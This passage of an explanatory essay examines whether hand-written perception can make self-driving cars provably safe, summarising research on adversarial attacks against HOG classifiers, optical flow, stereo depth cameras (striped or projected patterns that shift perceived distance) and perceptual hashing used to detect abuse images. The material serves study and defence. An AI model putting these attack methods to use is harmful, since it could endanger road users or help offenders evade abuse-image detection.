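Suppose a safety monitor requires at least 17.85 metres between a car and a pedestrian so that the car can stop in time. The monitor can apply this rule without error, but it relies on the detector's distance estimate. If the detector reports 20 metres when the pedestrian is 15 metres away, the check passes and the car may not stop in time. If engineers know that the detector's distance error never exceeds 3 metres, they can add that margin and require 20.85 metres. No extra distance helps if the detector misses the pedestrian altogether.

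*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, defends such guarantees. It combines a verified software core, Mobileye's rules, and reliability figures for the sensors to conclude that the risk has a provable limit "on the condition that the sensors work correctly". It concedes that real cars also rely on neural networks, and suggests that simple, verified code could restrict what those networks do.

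In the discussion of *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, Dietterich objected that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because a controller can be cautious only if perception reports its own uncertainty correctly. Dietterich considers this solved for familiar kinds of scene, but not for new ones. To recognise something new, a system needs an internal representation in which new things look different from known ones, and nobody can guarantee that a representation learned from known things will have this property. Predicting behaviour raises the same problem, since the road may contain toddlers, kangaroos or a vehicle that came on the market last week.

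The post's author agreed with this in general but defended a narrower claim, that a car need only avoid causing accidents, not prevent all of them. Similarly, programmers can prove that code is free of certain flaws even though a criminal may still trick an employee into revealing a password. Dietterich then suggested calling this "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The author changed the post's title accordingly.

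Another commenter doubted that verified code could usefully restrict a driving network, because either the limits would be so tight that the car drove badly, or nobody could prove that the permitted actions were safe. The author replied that speed and distance are easy to check. That is true if the car knows where everything is, so the reply does not answer Dietterich's objection.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers a similar objection, that the world is too complex to model. The paper argues that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

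(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a million and ten steps a second, this gives 96.5% for an hour of driving and 2.7% for 100 hours. The true figures would be higher, since most errors in the model wouldn't cause an accident, but the example shows how accurate the model must be for the guarantee to be useful.

The reply is partly fair, because road tests also rest on assumptions, such as that future roads will resemble past ones. But stating an assumption doesn't make it possible to check. For example, no known method can establish that a detector will never misplace a pedestrian by more than 3 metres, whatever the pedestrian or the weather. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative for a related reason. They think the necessary understanding of learned components is out of reach at present.

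The proponents also differ over how much a proof should cover. Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, wants formal models and proofs at several levels for self-driving cars, to prevent harms such as criminals taking control of many cars to block roads. The LessWrong post deliberately leaves out these wider problems.

### Where an explanation stops

Separate components make it easier to locate an error. After the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB could tell from the Mach-E's records that the camera system had missed the stationary car, but not why. By contrast, anyone who reads Apollo's code can see why it stops between two boxes. Investigators can trace an error back through the hand-written components to the learned one, but they usually can't explain why the learned one failed. A proof of the planner's safety doesn't cover the learned component either, because it assumes that the state estimate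 is correct or that its error stays within a limit.

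## Replacing learned perception with explicit algorithms

Hand-written planners and monitors inherit the errors of the learned perception they rely on, so engineers might try to write the perception by hand too. They did this for decades before neural networks became the standard method, and they still do for some tasks. Hand-written algorithms can describe edges, track movement, measure distance or check whether one image is a copy of another. Recognising objects is harder, so engineers usually wrote the first part of the program by hand and trained the rest.

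### Hand-designed features with a trained classifier

The best-known compromise uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which Dalal and Triggs introduced in 2005 for detecting people. The gradient here is the change in brightness across the picture, not the gradient of a loss. The procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the picture to grey and calculate, at each pixel, how steeply the brightness changes and in which direction.
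2. Divide the picture into square cells, for example of 8 by 8 pixels.
3. In each cell, add up the strength of the changes separately for each of several ranges of direction, for example six.
4. Rescale the totals within blocks of one or more neighbouring cells, so that a dim picture gives roughly the same numbers as a bright one.

A 64-by-64-pixel picture has 64 such cells, which gives 384 numbers, and a classifier turns these into a label. People chose every step of the HOG procedure, but the classifier's parameters are learned from data.

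Such coarse totals don't necessarily discard tiny perturbations. Hsain and colleagues used a neural network's adversarial examples to fool non-neural classifiers that relied on these features. They reported accuracy losses of up to 59.1%, but these are hard to interpret because the researchers measured them on the pictures they had used for training. For one version of the features, the table also gives each classifier's cross-validation accuracy on new pictures.

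| Classifier | Training pictures, unaltered | Same pictures, FGSM at 4/255 | Same pictures, FGSM at 8/255 | New pictures, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine with curved boundary | 74.3% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 33.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3% | 30.4% | 13.9% | 26.9% |
| Support vector machine with flat boundary | 42.0% | 27.4% | 17.7% | 41.3% |
| Decision tree | 35.2% | 20.8% | 14.9% | 23.4% |

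At 4/255, three of the four classifiers did about as well on attacked training pictures as on new, unaltered ones. Much of their apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from memorisation, since even a small change can stop a picture from matching the memorised version. The classifier with a flat boundary had memorised very little, and its accuracy still fell from 42.0% to 27.4%. At 8/255, all four fell well below their accuracy on new pictures and came close to the 10% expected from guessing. So the features don't protect a trained classifier, even against an attack designed without knowledge of them, but the 59.1% figure probably overstates the damage.

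Rescaling over larger blocks improved the first classifier in the table, which kept 59.8% accuracy at 4/255 with blocks of 3 by 3 cells, compared with 31.0% when each cell was its own block. A likely reason is that rescaling a cell on its own magnifies faint changes in plain areas such as sky, where a perturbation can easily create false edges. In a larger block, strong edges nearby keep the faint ones small.

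The experiment can't show how a fully explicit recogniser would perform, because every classifier in it learned from examples.

### Classical optical flow

Optical flow is the apparent movement of each pixel from one video frame to the next. Classical methods compute it from a written formula. They assume that a point keeps its brightness as it moves, and look for the movement (u, v) of every pixel that solves

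minimise over u, v: Σ ρ( I(x, y, t) − I(x + u, y + v, t + 1) ) + λ · (unevenness of the movement),

where I is the brightness at a given place and time, ρ converts each mismatch into a penalty, and λ sets how strongly the method prefers neighbouring pixels to move together.

In *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) searched for a small patch that would make neural networks reverse the direction of the movement they estimate. The researchers optimised the patch against two networks, FlowNet2 and PWC-Net, and tested it on seven methods using driving footage from the KITTI collection. The table gives the average distance, in pixels, between the estimated and the true movement.

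| Method | Type | Error without patch | Error with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | Network | 14.56 | 86.12 |
| FlowNet2 | Network | 11.90 | 36.13 |
| PWC-Net | Network | 11.03 | 11.01 |
| SpyNet | Network | 20.26 | 20.39 |
| Back2Future | Network | 17.49 | 17.44 |
| EpicFlow | Classical | 4.52 | 4.66 |
| LDOF | Classical | 9.20 | 9.17 |

The patch barely affected the classical methods, but nobody had optimised it against them. Three of the networks resisted it equally well, including PWC-Net, which it had been optimised against. There is some reason to expect less damage in a classical method, because a patch changes the brightness terms only where it appears and can affect other areas only through the preference for smooth motion. In FlowNetC, a patch covering about 0.5% of the image could corrupt the estimates over as much as half of it. Still, a fair test would need a patch optimised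 against LDOF or EpicFlow.

Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, found that part of Ranjan and colleagues' original result came from scaling the images incorrectly for FlowNetC and FlowNet2. With the correct scaling and a patch in the worst position, FlowNet2's error rose only from 10.07 to 12.40, while FlowNetC's still rose from 11.50 to 52.66.

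Schrodi and colleagues traced FlowNetC's weakness to the layer that matches small regions of one frame with regions of the next. Each region covered only 31 by 31 pixels, and the patch had a repeating pattern, so a region inside it matched several others equally well. They drew a patch of black and white stripes by hand, without any search, and it raised FlowNetC's error to 46.12. After they enlarged the regions to 103 by 103 pixels and improved the training, the error with the striped patch was 13.08.

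This repair does not stop other attacks. Schrodi and colleagues could make flow networks output any movement they chose, including a movement field shaped like the number 42, by changing each pixel value by at most about 5 steps out of 255. That attack requires access to the images and the network's parameters.

Adding a hand-written filter in front of the network doesn't solve the problem either. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) tested two filters that look for areas with unusually strong brightness changes, then darken or paint over them. Real scenes also contain sharp edges, and on unaltered frames the darkening filter raised the error of GMA, an accurate recent network, from 0.61 to 1.55 pixels. An attacker who knows the rule can also design a smoother patch that stays below the filter's threshold.

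### Stereo depth and repeating stripes

A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. A near object shifts more between them than a distant one, which gives its distance:

depth = f × B / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses, and d is the shift in pixels, known as the disparity. Block matching is a simple written procedure for finding d:

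1. Take a small block of pixels from the left picture.
2. Compare it with blocks in the same row of the right picture, at shifts of 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to a limit such as 63.
3. Calculate a matching cost for each shift, for example by adding up the differences in brightness.
4. Choose the shift with the lowest cost.

Suppose the focal length is 700 pixels and the lenses are 12 centimetres apart, so f × B = 84. The back of a van 6 metres away then shifts by 14 pixels. If someone covers it with vertical stripes that repeat every 6 centimetres, the pattern repeats every 7 pixels in the picture. The block then matches almost equally well at shifts of 7, 14, 21 and 28 pixels, which correspond to distances of 12, 6, 4 and 3 metres. Tiny differences in matching error determine which distance the program outputs.

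*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can control this choice with simple repeating patterns, which exploit the way stereo cameras divide a scene into pixels and align the two pictures. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving program. The researchers had projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026).

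Neural networks trained to estimate depth from stereo pictures had a similar weakness, but plain repetition did not fool every network. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) inserted a patch of repeated texture into driving pictures at a distance of 7 metres, and the network RAFT-Stereo placed it at 7.1 metres. When they left regular gaps between the repeats in both directions, the estimate rose to 14.1 metres. They then used a gradient search to design the gaps and texture together, which made the patch more effective. A printed version also fooled an Intel RealSense depth camera.

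Engineers had known for years that repeating patterns can cause depth errors in stereo cameras. *BKM For Tuning D435 and D415 Cameras* (Grunnet-Jepsen, 2018) advised users of Intel's cameras to avoid repetitive structures. These errors also occur without an attacker. In a forum post titled *wrong depth estimation cased by repetitive patterns*, a user describes a stereo camera that measured a door grille as much closer than it was, creating false obstacles that could stop a robot.

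Glare, like stripes, can cause a false match. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes an attack that shines two projectors at a stereo camera. The algorithm matches the bright spot from one projector with the spot from the other, as if they were a single object, and reports an obstacle nearby. It makes this mistake because it only compares patterns of brightness and can't identify the spots as glare, as a person would.

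Explicit matching can make a learned system harder to attack. *Towards Adversarially Robust and Domain Generalizable Stereo Matching* (2021) replaces a network's learned features with the census transform, a hand-written procedure that records only whether each neighbour of a pixel is brighter or darker than that pixel. If neighbouring pixels have values of 120 and 150, an attacker who can change each by 8 can narrow the gap to 14 but can't reverse the order. On a blank wall, where neighbouring values differ by only 1 or 2, the attacker can easily reverse it. The paper found this design more robust to attack, but the census transform alone couldn't handle hidden surfaces, transparent objects or reflections, so the rest of the system remained learned.

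### Perceptual hashing

Some recognition tasks are narrow enough that programmers can write the whole algorithm by hand. In perceptual hashing, a program decides whether a picture is a copy of one in a database. It computes a code, called a hash, that should stay nearly the same if someone resizes or compresses the picture, and reports a match if this hash differs from a stored one by less than a threshold. Online platforms use perceptual hashing to find known images of child sexual abuse. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ compute the hash with hand-written formulas, while Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network.

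Steinebach found in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (2024) that PhotoDNA is robust to ordinary changes such as lossy compression. It is much less robust to deliberate attacks. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reconstructed its formula in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (2026) and found that it has usable gradients, as a neural network does. Their attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time and took seconds or minutes on a laptop. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of them work on the version in use.

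An attacker can evade a hand-written hashing method without knowing its formula. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) attacked five such methods using only their outputs, and more than 99.9% of the altered images escaped detection while keeping their visible content. Knowing the formula makes the attack more precise, and for some of these methods the mathematics is simple enough to calculate the smallest successful change directly.

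Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) object in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* that such experiments allow too many queries or too much visible distortion. They tried several attacks on 100 images, limiting the distortion and allowing at most 5,000 queries per image. The best attack succeeded on 1% of images for PDQ, 28% for NeuralHash and 92% for PhotoDNA. They describe all three methods as notably robust, but their PhotoDNA result contradicts this. NeuralHash, the only learned method, came between the two hand-written ones, so writing the formula by hand did not by itself determine how well a method resisted attack.

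Other learned hashes also fail against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, attacked eight of them this way and succeeded 98.6% of the time on average. Their defence lowered the success rate to 11.8% without retraining. It makes a tiny protective change to each picture before publication, then bases the decision on many comparisons of noisy copies, as in randomised smoothing.

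Hashing programs can also match unrelated pictures. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found different faces with identical NeuralHash codes after computing about 65,000 hashes. They also found different pictures with very similar PhotoDNA codes. Such false matches limit how far a platform can loosen its threshold to catch altered copies. Jain and colleagues estimate that a threshold loose enough to make their attack harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day on a large messaging service.

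### No written rule for a pedestrian

Explicit methods can measure a lot about a pedestrian without recognising that it is a person. A stereo camera can detect an object 1.7 metres tall and 6 metres ahead, and optical flow can show that it is moving left. This is often enough for emergency braking, because a car should avoid any solid object.

Explicit algorithms aren't enough for ordinary driving. A car should slow down for a child at the kerb but not for a litter bin, and it has to detect whether a traffic light is red. Suppose an engineer defines a pedestrian as an upright object between 1 and 2 metres tall that is much narrower than it is high. The rule includes signposts and excludes a crouching child or a person in a wheelchair. The engineer could add an exception for wheelchairs, but then the program would need a rule for recognising wheelchairs in every position, even when partly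 hidden behind parked cars.

This is why even the HOG approach to detecting people used a trained classifier. Hand-designed features also reduce accuracy. In Hsain and colleagues' experiment, the best HOG classifier recognised 41.3% of new pictures, while the neural network used to create the attacks recognised 89%. The gap is large, although the researchers weren't trying to build the best possible HOG classifier.

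### Which flaws people can repair

Anyone who reads the code for block matching can see why stripes defeat it. An engineer can then add a rule that accepts the best match only if its matching error is clearly lower than any other match's. If shifts of 7, 14 and 21 pixels have errors of 102, 100 and 101, the program reports no distance at that point. Keselman (2017) describes an Intel depth camera that removes doubtful matches and never fills the gaps with invented values. Bhupathiraju and colleagues developed a newer defence that uses similarity scores to detect and suppress false depths. According to the University of Florida, the defence required only a software change for traditional algorithms, but the neural networks themselves had to be modified.

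The drawback of this repair is that the planner must now handle the gaps. If it treats a gap as empty road, an attacker can hide the back of a van by covering it with stripes. But if it treats every gap as an obstacle, the car may stop for a harmless fence.

A flaw in written code can be hard to fix even when its cause is known. Deryck and colleagues identified the properties of PhotoDNA's formula that make it easy to attack, but changing the formula would change the hashes it produces, so platforms would have to recompute their databases from the original pictures. The new formula might also be vulnerable.

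People can sometimes trace and repair a flaw in a learned system too. FlowNetC's designers, for example, had made its matching regions too small. Repair is much harder when the flaw is in the trained weights, as with KataGo's misjudgment of rings, because researchers have no single number to correct.

Some errors occur because the data fit more than one answer, not because of a fault in the code or the weights. Suppose a striped wall fills the view of both lenses in the earlier example. A wall 6 metres away with stripes every 6 centimetres and a wall 12 metres away with stripes every 12 centimetres can produce exactly the same pair of pictures, because the disparity is 14 pixels in one case and 7 in the other, and the pattern repeats every 7 pixels. No algorithm, handwritten or learned, can determine the distance from these two pictures alone. The car needs another measurement, for example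 from radar or from a new position. If it moves 1 metre closer, the stripes repeat every 8.4 pixels on the nearer wall and every 7.6 on the farther one, so a program that knows how far the car has moved can tell the walls apart.
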